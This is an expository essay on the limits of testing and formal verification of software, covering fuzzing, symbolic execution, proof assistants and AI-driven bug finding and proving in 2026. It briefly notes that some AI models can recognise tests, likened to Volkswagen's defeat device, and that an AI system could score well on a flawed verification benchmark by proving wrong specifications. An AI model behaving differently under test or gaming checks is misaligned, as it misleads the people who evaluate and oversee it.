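A program with *n* components of ten branches each has 2¹⁰ⁿ paths through the whole program, but only 1,024 × *n* to study if each component is examined separately. Going from ten components to twenty raises the first number from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁶⁰, but only doubles the second, from 10,240 to 20,480. The number of paths to study therefore grows linearly instead of exponentially, provided that the components stay the same size and their interfaces continue to hide their internal details.

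Cao counts the ways in which components could be connected, rather than paths. Each pair of components either interacts or doesn't, so *n* components have 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² possible patterns of connection. A finished program has only one of these patterns, and its readers don't need to study the others. Even by this measure, dividing a program makes the number of possible patterns grow far more slowly as components are added. A hundred components have about 10¹⁴⁹⁰ possible patterns if any pair may interact. If they must form a hierarchy with a single route between any two components, they have 100⁹⁸, or 10¹⁹⁶. For *n* components in such a hierarchy, the number is nⁿ⁻².

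Cao doesn't prove the claim, and the proposed alternative also relies on division, since its AI agent splits a task into subproblems and handles each one independently. If division couldn't change how difficulty grows, it would help the agent no more than it helps a human engineer.

The objection is more persuasive for badly divided programs. If every component can affect every other in ways that nobody can summarise, studying them separately may not reduce the work even by a constant factor, because checking the 10,240 local paths no longer shows how the whole program behaves. Many real programs are probably somewhere between well divided and badly divided. If only pairs of components can conflict, doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the comparisons, which a large team may be able to handle. But each new component doubles the number of groups to check if any group of components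 can conflict.

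## What testing can and cannot show about untried behaviour

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. That allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. Each took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users still needed every one to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

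Today, a computer trying a billion multiplications a second could test every case in this example in about seven months. But ordinary laptops now multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

A test runs a program once with chosen inputs and a chosen starting state, so it shows only a sample of what the program can do. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence". The newsletter *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for small programs with few enough inputs that a tester can try them all. For example, eight tests are enough to establish what the pool program charges everyone. For larger programs, tests can still support a weaker conclusion about how often the program fails.

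### What a run of successes supports

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its runs. The chance that *N* independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *N* successes, we can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

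p ≈ 3/N

After 300 successful runs and no failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails on fewer than one run in 100. After 3,000, the limit is one in 1,000. The confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

The number of possible behaviours doesn't appear in this formula. The same 3,000 successes give the same limit on the failure rate for a program with eight paths as for one with 2¹⁰⁰, much as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Testers can therefore estimate how often a program fails without understanding it.

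But the formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose one pool visitor in 500 is a child member who comes in the evening. A tester who checks the fees of 300 randomly chosen visitors has a 55 percent chance of missing every such child, and would have to check about 1,500 visitors for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A tester who checks only morning visitors will never find the negative fee, however many they check.

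Testing also depends on the tester recognising a wrong answer and on the program staying the same. Strictly speaking, a programmer who changes one line has a new program that has never been tested, although most of its behaviour may be unchanged.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, note that errors often appear in components that have worked for months when an application suddenly gains many users. The new users may have combinations of data in their accounts that no earlier user had.

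### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Official tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars violated the assumption of random sampling, because the cars' software was designed to detect the test and reduce emissions only while it lasted. Suppose regulators had tested 300 of these cars and all had passed. The formula would put the failure rate in official tests at no more than 1 percent, but every car might still have exceeded the emissions limit on the road, and another 300 official tests would not have revealed it.

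Since 2017, the European Union has required new car models to have their emissions measured on the road as well as in the laboratory. Traffic and weather make each drive different, so it is harder to write software that recognises a road test. Some trained AI models can also recognise a test, which creates a similar problem for their developers.

People could also find the deception without driving anywhere. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues reported finding the conditions that the engine software used to recognise a test. These compared the car's progress with the time and distance profiles of known tests. This fits Dijkstra's view that the only hope of showing a mechanism to be correct is to examine its structure rather than treat it as a black box.

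### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers often want software that controls an aircraft or a nuclear reactor to fail no more than once in a billion hours. To support that claim with the 3/N formula, they would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would need about 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, carrying passengers during the test and each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

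Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that only just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years.

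Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement may still require an impractical amount of testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix but on less than 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued in a control system with ten inputs a second, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take an average of 340,000 years of testing.

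Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 versions of a program a million inputs each, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Different programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at these low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the rates directly.

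Testing is more feasible if a program rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected testing time of 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and systems that receive inputs less often usually need more time for each one.

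Testing is much more informative about modest targets. A company that would accept one failure in 10,000 hours needs 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies running at once can complete in less than two weeks. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Software that controls an aircraft may be far more reliable than that, but its builders need evidence other than test results to show it.

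### Choosing tests instead of drawing them at random

A tester who wants to find faults, rather than estimate how often they occur, does not need to imitate real use. A common method is to measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests run, and then add tests for the code they missed.

High coverage can be easy to achieve and still leave serious gaps. In the pool program, three visitors who each qualify for a different discount are enough to run every line and to make every `if` condition true at least once and false at least once. They pay 6, 8 and 9 euros, which all look right, so the tester reaches complete coverage without seeing the negative fee.

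GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a function in a web server that divides a number by 4,312 minus a value supplied by the user. The function ran 1,910 times during testing without a failure, but it would have divided by zero if anyone had supplied 4,312. Coverage is therefore better evidence of what testers have missed than of what they have checked, because running a line once tests it with only one set of values.

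Testers can also choose combinations of settings systematically. A *covering array* is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, or some larger number. For example, ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues show 13 tests that cover every combination of any three settings. This is possible because ten settings contain 120 groups of three, and each test covers one combination for every group.

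The reduction in tests is much greater with more settings. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Testing*, considers a system with 34 switches, which has about 17 billion possible inputs. Thirty-three tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 are enough for any four. The number of tests needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of switches, so doubling the switches to 68 would require only about a fifth more tests, while squaring the number of possible inputs.

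This works well if few failures need more than a handful of conditions, as the NIST studies suggest. Even then, covering only pairs can miss 10 to 40 percent or more of bugs, according to Kuhn and colleagues. If a failure needs ten particular switch settings, 85 tests have only about an 8 percent chance of triggering it. Many real inputs also have thousands of possible values, which the tester must first reduce to a few representative ones. A covering array won't reveal the web server's fault unless someone thinks to include 4,312 among the values.

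### Toyota's stopped tasks

Testers also have to decide which conditions to vary. A tester who covers every combination of speed, gear and pedal position in a car might still not test what happens when part of the software has stopped working. According to investigators in a court case, a change to a single bit could stop part of Toyota's throttle software from working.

Stopping different sets of 25 tasks would allow 33.5 million combinations, but only 2,625 of these involve stopping one, two or three tasks. Engineers could try all 2,625 by *fault injection*, deliberately causing failures to see how a program responds. A covering array for 25 switches would need far fewer tests, but many of them would stop about half the tasks. The car might then not run at all, which would hide the effect of stopping just one task.

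Even 2,625 tests would leave many cases untested, because the effect of a stopped task can depend on what the driver is doing and on exactly when the task stops. But a small number of carefully chosen tests would have covered the simplest failures, which is more useful than knowing that tens of millions of combinations remained untested.

NASA cautioned in its 2011 report that although its engineers had found no electronic flaw in the system, this did not prove there was none, because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could show that a modern car's electronics and software had no errors. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when the searchers can state which conditions they covered, but it is weak evidence about conditions they left out.

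### Knowing the right answer

Generating thousands of tests is of little use if nobody knows what the program should do in each of them. A pool manager can work out the correct fee by hand for eight tests, but 8,000 might be too many. Computer scientists call the difficulty of determining the correct result the *oracle problem*.

One solution is *property-based testing*, in which a tester states something that should be true of every result and lets a tool generate the inputs. The tool QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000, made this approach popular. For the pool, the property might be that no fee is below zero, which the tester can state without knowing the correct fee for any visitor. If the tool picks the three yes/no answers at random, each test has a one in eight chance of producing a negative fee, so 20 tests have a 93 percent chance of finding the fault.

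The tests check only what the property specifies, which is a small part of what the software should do. A fee that is 2 euros too high would still satisfy the property. A tester can add more properties, such as that a discount never raises the fee, but has to think of them first.

### Fuzzing with feedback

*Fuzzing* avoids most of the oracle problem by looking for crashes and other obvious faults. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Purely random inputs rarely reach much of the program's code, because most programs immediately reject data in the wrong format.

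Suppose a program accepts a file only if the file begins with the letters POOL. Each character takes one byte, which has 256 possible values, so a random file has about a one-in-4.3-billion chance of being accepted. Modern fuzzers do much better by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. If the program checks the letters one at a time, a file that begins with P reaches code that the others don't. The fuzzer keeps this file and makes small changes to it until one begins with PO, and so on. If the fuzzer always changes the right character, each letter takes about 256 tries, and all four take roughly 1,000.

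Feedback therefore lets the fuzzer pass the checks one at a time, so the attempts needed for each check are added together rather than multiplied. This does not work if the program compares all four letters in a single step, although some fuzzers get around this by recording the values that the program compares.

Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects. Fuzzing clearly finds many faults, but these totals don't measure how many it leaves.

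In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a program for playing audio and video that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for seven years. The fuzzers reached only about 19 percent of its code. The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a component that comes with two popular document viewers but was missing from the version OSS-Fuzz tested. A team that has signed up for fuzzing may wrongly believe that all its software is being tested.

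Fuzzers miss other faults because of how they work. They give each run only a few milliseconds, but one flaw in a PDF library took 12 hours to trigger because a counter had to go up about four billion times. Another, in the XML library libxml2, needs an input larger than two gigabytes, but a popular fuzzer limits inputs to one megabyte by default. Most fuzzers also ignore the order in which a program reaches different pieces of code, so they may discard an input that reaches a new state by running familiar code in a new order.

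People have to write a small piece of code for each part of a program they want to fuzz, and AI has helped them write it. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google had used language models to extend fuzzing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. This uncovered a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that was probably two decades old. Google said that the existing human-written code for fuzzing OpenSSL could not have found it.

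### Solving for the input that fails

*Symbolic execution* uses algebra rather than trial and error to find inputs that make a program fail. A tool represents the user's value with a symbol, such as *x*, instead of a particular number, and tracks how the web server's function uses it. When the tool reaches the division, it uses a solver to check whether the divisor, 4,312 − *x*, can equal zero. The solver finds that this happens when *x* = 4,312, which gives the tool a failing test.

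The tool also collects the conditions that lead down each path. If a program fails only when x is above 100, below 106 and divisible by 7, the solver can find 105 without trying the other numbers. One calculation covers every value that follows the same path, so the method works well even when the range of inputs is huge.

Symbolic execution works less well when a program has a huge number of paths. McCabe's program with 25 independent `if` statements could require a separate calculation for each of its 33.5 million paths, and a loop of unlimited length could require infinitely many. Some conditions, such as those involving encryption, are also too hard for solvers. Testers therefore often combine the method with ordinary runs of the program, which is called *concolic* testing. GitHub's researcher recommends this, along with reading the code, for faults that fuzzers can't reach.

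### What AI models found in 2026

AI models can now combine several of these methods by reading code to guess where it might fail, then writing and running a test to check the guess. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used AI in this way on a large scale.

Mozilla had tried earlier models, including GPT-4, but they reported too many bugs that didn't exist. The new system's prompt stated that a particular file contained a bug and instructed a model to find it and build a test that triggered it. Many copies of the model ran on different files at once. Because a working test confirms that something is wrong, the developers no longer had to investigate every plausible-sounding guess.

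Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025. In April 2026 they fixed 423. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of these for one release, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. A high-severity bug isn't necessarily enough on its own for an attacker to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of protection.

Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. One appeared only when a web page added more than 65,535 rows to a table with an unusual setting, and fuzzers had missed it for years. Another depended on an interaction between features in distant parts of the browser.

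Researchers at Anthropic found similar faults in other software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table showing which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per picture, but an attacker can create a picture with 65,536. Slices are numbered from zero, so the last one is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice, and writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.

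The mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the mistake.

In the operating system OpenBSD, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a computer over the internet. Triggering it required a number to pass as both below one limit and above a higher one. This was possible because the program compared numbers by subtracting them, and a value far enough away made both comparisons give the wrong answer. A reader of the code would reasonably have dismissed it as impossible. Carlini and colleagues ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

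Other searches have been just as productive. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel. According to Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Google found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely than others to let attackers run their own code remotely. This may partly reflect what people ask the models to look for.

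Finding faults is now faster than dealing with them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities. Its models had produced nearly 38,000 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real, so false alarms explain little of the backlog.

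*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations that may have come from rushed patches. Each patch changes the program, so it needs testing too.

### What old bugs imply about earlier testing

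The FFmpeg fault shows that a long record of successes can mean little outside the conditions that produced it. If the five million runs of the faulty line had been independent trials, the 3/N formula would have put its failure rate below one in 1.6 million. That estimate might well be correct for ordinary videos and the files that the testing tools generated, but it doesn't apply to files made by an attacker, who can put 65,536 slices in every picture.

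Software can therefore work reliably for decades and still contain old bugs. These bugs are good evidence against the idea that code must be nearly free of vulnerabilities because many people have used, tested and reviewed it. They also cast some doubt on Google's estimate that five-year-old code has several times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The estimate is based on vulnerabilities that people had already found, and AI models are now finding others in the old code.

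Nobody can tell from these discoveries how many bugs remain. Firefox's steady 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 reflected the search methods as well as the code, so the rate didn't show that the supply of bugs was limited. A future fall in discoveries would be encouraging, but it could also mean that the current models had found all the bugs they could. Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

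Failed searches can be more informative when someone knows why they failed. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's protections by altering certain shared objects that privileged parts of the browser rely on. Mozilla changed the design to make these objects unalterable by default, rather than repairing each case separately. Mozilla's records show that the AI model repeatedly tried the same kind of escape and that this change stopped it. Mozilla can expect further attempts of that kind to fail because of the design, not because of how many have already failed.

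## Proving that something holds for every run

Mozilla's engineers can explain why one kind of attack on Firefox no longer works. A proof makes such an explanation exact and shows that it holds for every run. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a machine checking the proof. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that no tool can do this automatically for every program.

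### What no tool can do

Suppose someone had written a Python function, `halts(program, data)`, that always correctly reports whether a program would eventually stop if it received certain data. A programmer could then write this:

```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

The new function, `contrary`, takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as data. If it would, `contrary` loops forever. Otherwise `contrary` stops. When `contrary` is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if the answer from `halts` is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will loop forever. The answer is wrong either way, so nobody can write a version of `halts` that is always right. This is the *halting problem*, and Turing's proof used the same kind of self-reference.

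Many other questions are impossible to answer in general for the same reason. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program ever returns a negative fee. To find out whether some unrelated program stops, we could write a fee calculator that first runs that program and then returns −1. The calculator would return a negative fee exactly when the other program stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a general version of this argument. It shows that no method can correctly answer, for every program, a yes/no question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The result doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

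Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always finishes and is always right. It doesn't prevent anyone from answering the question for a particular program, and researchers have done so for all 16.7 trillion five-rule Turing machines. A tool can also be useful if it sometimes reports that it doesn't know. For some programs, though, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to settle the question. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one such program, a Turing machine with 7,910 rules, but they had designed it for that purpose.

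Turing's result also depends on unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a program that receives no further input eventually stops or repeats itself. It is logically possible to determine which will happen, but doing so can take too long. Undecidability therefore explains much less than its fame might suggest about why builders can't fully understand their software.

### An argument that covers every round of a loop

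Suppose the pool divides its visitors into groups for swimming lessons. The program below takes two inputs: `left`, the number of visitors not yet in a group, and `size`, the number in a full group.

```
1  full = 0
2  while left >= size:
3      left = left - size
4      full = full + 1
5  print(full, left)
```

With 23 visitors and groups of five, it prints 4 and 3. There is no limit to the number of visitors, so the program has infinitely many possible runs. Let *N* be the number of visitors at the start. Whenever a run reaches line 2, the following is true:

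full × size + left = N

The equation is true at the start of the first round, because `full` is 0 and `left` is *N*. If it is true at the start of a round, it is still true at the end. Line 3 lowers `left` by one group, and line 4 raises `full` by 1, which adds one group to the product, so the total stays the same. These two checks prove that the equation holds after any number of rounds. Computer scientists call such a statement a *loop invariant*.

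The loop ends only when `left` is smaller than `size`. Line 3 runs only when `left` is at least as large as `size`, so it can't make `left` negative. So whenever the program prints its results, every visitor is either in a full group or among a remainder too small to fill one.

If `size` is 0, line 3 changes nothing and the loop never ends, even though the invariant is true in every round. To show that the loop ends, a proof needs a quantity that falls in each round and can't fall indefinitely. If `size` is at least 1, `left` is such a quantity. A programmer who hadn't thought about groups of zero would have to consider them to complete the proof.

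Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. It is also true that `left` never becomes negative, but that alone wouldn't prove how many groups there are. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, notes that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write such statements. Much of the history of verification consists of attempts to spare developers from having to write them.

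### Tracking ranges instead of exact values

In 1977 the French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a theory called *abstract interpretation*, in which a tool works through a program using descriptions of the stored values instead of the values themselves. The simplest description is a range. In the original pool program, the price starts at 12. Its range is 6 to 12 after the child discount, 2 to 12 after the member discount, and −1 to 12 after the evening discount.

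The tool has considered the three discounts without following any individual path. With thirty discounts, it would need thirty such steps, although the program would have more than a billion paths. Each range includes every price possible at that point, so if the last range had stayed above zero, the tool would have proved that no fee is negative. Here the last range includes −1, so the tool correctly raises an alarm.

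If child members get no evening discount, the lowest fee is 2 euros. The tool still arrives at −1, a false alarm, because a range doesn't record which visitors received which discounts. A more detailed description would avoid this false alarm but require more work. However, Rice's theorem implies that any tool that always finishes and never misses a real fault must raise false alarms for some programs.

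Loops need one more approximation. In the lesson program, the range of `full` could be 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on, so a tool that followed every round of the loop would never finish. Instead, when the tool detects that the range keeps growing, it replaces the range with "0 or more" and checks that this still holds after another round.

The best-known success of this method is Astrée, a tool that the Cousots and their colleagues in Paris began building in 2001. In 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of errors such as dividing by zero or reading beyond the end of a list. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Astrée's designers had tailored it to this kind of program, for example by adding special descriptions for the formulas that smooth sensor readings. Aircraft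 software is also unusually orderly, and Astrée didn't at first support programs that request more memory while running. The proof covered only a fixed set of errors, not whether the aircraft would respond correctly to its pilot.

### Searching states instead of paths

*Model checking*, which American and French researchers developed independently in the early 1980s, examines every state a system can reach. This can take far less work than following every path, because many paths lead to the same state. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but each thread can be in only 11 positions, counting the start, so there are 121 combinations of positions. Three such threads can interleave in 5.55 trillion ways, with 1,331 combinations of positions.

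Shared data increase the number of states, because the same positions can occur with different stored values. At the pool's turnstiles, for example, after both visitors have entered, the count may be two higher than before or only one higher, which is wrong. A model checker would find the wrong state and list the steps that lead to it. A programmer can fix a fault much more easily with those steps than with a warning that something may be wrong.

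The number of states can still be enormous, so many model checkers store descriptions of whole sets of states. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and can reach every state in which an even number of them are on, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ states. A diagram with about 200 points can represent them all, because it only has to show, for each switch in order, whether the number on so far is odd or even. In 1990 Jerry Burch and colleagues used such diagrams to check circuits with more than 10²⁰ states.

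This compression depends on regularity, and some simple operations have too little of it. In 1991 Randal Bryant proved that such a diagram for a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order the digits are checked in. This method would therefore also work poorly on the multiplier that Dijkstra could not test exhaustively.

### Long proofs with a small checker

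Methods based on ranges and state searches limit what a specification can express. To prove nearly anything that can be stated precisely, people use a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). They write the proof in a formal language, and a small part of the assistant, called the *kernel* (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), checks every step. In Lorica's (2026) interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator Leo de Moura explains that although Lean is a large program, anyone relying on a proof needs to trust only this kernel.

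For decades people wrote these proofs by hand, which took a great deal of work. CompCert, a compiler for C, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification and dates it to 2005. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

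Before the seL4 proof, testing and use had revealed 16 faults in the C code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues, who had no part in building CompCert, reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, the only wrong translations they had found came from parts that the proof didn't cover.

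If effort grew in proportion to length, a proof of the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take more than 90,000 person-years. Part of the effort on seL4 went into reusable tools, so a second project of that size would take less work. But unlike Linux, seL4 was written with the proof in mind. For most software, a proof of this kind was not feasible.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

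Such proofs have since come to take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the verification company Theorem, describes proofs that Claude produced for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Nobody had designed these libraries with proof in mind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

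The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, so each had small test programs for fuzzing. Anthropic and Theorem took 239 of these and turned the expected result of each test into a claim about every input under 64 megabytes: the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed *assertion*, a check that stops the program if something its programmers rely on is false. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

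Estimates of the amount of proof differ. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the work, gives about 180 million lines in total and about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines. The figure for one program fits the lower total better, since 239 proofs of that length would come to 143 million lines. It also implies about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, which is higher than seL4's ratio per line of C, although one line of C can become several instructions.

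A failed proof attempt can lead directly to a bug, because the step that can't be completed often involves an input for which the statement is false. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files, and could cause a write beyond the memory set aside for some data. Claude also wrote fixes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used method of compressing data, conforms to its published standard, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

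The proofs are about compiled machine code rather than the C source. This avoids having to trust the compiler, and one model of the machine can work for programs in many languages. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reasons for a proof about an entire Linux program on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V, a different family, so most people who use these libraries run different machine code from the code in the proofs. A memory error in the C source would usually show up on both kinds of processor, so the proofs are good evidence about the x86 version, but they don't prove anything about it.

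The proofs also depend on a model of the machine that allows only one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The model leaves out faulty hardware and *dynamic linking*, in which a program loads shared code as it starts. Anthropic published specifications for some programs that Claude could not prove correct. Anthropic said that other proofs had required changes to the code, so those proofs apply to the repaired versions, which users may not have yet.

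The proofs also cover only the code that the original tests reached. OSS-Fuzz's tests for GStreamer missed most of its code, and a proof based on them would miss the same parts. A program can also behave badly without crashing. The pool program would pass a proof of this kind, because charging −1 euro is not a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that bugs that break an application's unwritten rules rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect.

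### Proving the wrong statement

Any of these proofs may be mathematically correct and still prove a statement that nobody wanted. If the pool's manager asks for a proof that no fee is negative, a program that lets everyone in free satisfies the specification. If a sorting routine's specification requires only that the results be in order, the routine can return an empty list. A second requirement would fix each specification, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

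Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. The argument holds for proofs but not for specifications, which have no such checker.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research on AI models that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The researchers gave one model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's formal version kept the wrong number but specified that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal claim applies to nothing and counts as true. Anyone could prove it, and a checker would accept the proof.

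Such mistakes are common even in specifications that people have reviewed. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems write verified code. The audit found that 80 of the problems had arguably wrong specifications, which CLEVER's creators had accepted. An AI system could therefore score well by proving that its programs meet a wrong specification.

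The same difficulty arises in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, presents a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's type for whole numbers includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake makes the statement impossible to prove, so it would be noticed quickly. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove may go unnoticed. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it would.

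A reader can check a two-line statement, but some statements depend on far more. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. A full specification of software can be similarly long, and the one for seL4 ran to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code. It describes what the system does without the details of how, but readers still have to understand thousands of lines.

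Some software has no specification. Python's manual covers normal use, but in unusual cases the language is defined by whatever CPython, its standard implementation, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy 4,071 of CPython's functions into the proof checker Lean and prove statements about them, with a separate agent checking each copy. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory with ordinary code. Much of the benefit probably came from the proof checker forcing the agents to settle what happens in every unusual case.

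Keles thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program someone has proved. He also doubts that proof can ever cover everything. A database has a fairly clear definition of correctness, but a user interface is harder to specify because it depends partly on taste.

### Proofs about a different machine

A proof can also have the right specification and describe a machine that doesn't exist. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Jon Bentley used *binary search*, the method of repeatedly halving a sorted list, to teach programmers how to argue that a program is correct. His version used a loop invariant much like the one for the pool's lesson groups. To find the middle of the part of the list still under consideration, it computed:

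mid = (low + high) / 2

In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, reported that this line was wrong. A whole number in Java usually occupies 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.5 billion, their sum is too large, and the computer continues counting from the lowest possible negative number. The calculated midpoint is then about minus 797 million, and the program fails. Java's version had contained this fault for about nine years. The failure can occur only in lists of more than a billion entries, which hardly anyone had when Bentley wrote his proof.

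The proof's reasoning was correct, since the line works for the whole numbers of mathematics and for Python's, which are limited only by memory. Bloch recommended computing `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives the same middle without exceeding the limit. A machine-checked proof with an accurate model of 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the fault, because the step that assumes `mid` lies between `low` and `high` would have failed. The case is a good reason to model the machine accurately, but it doesn't show that proof is unreliable.

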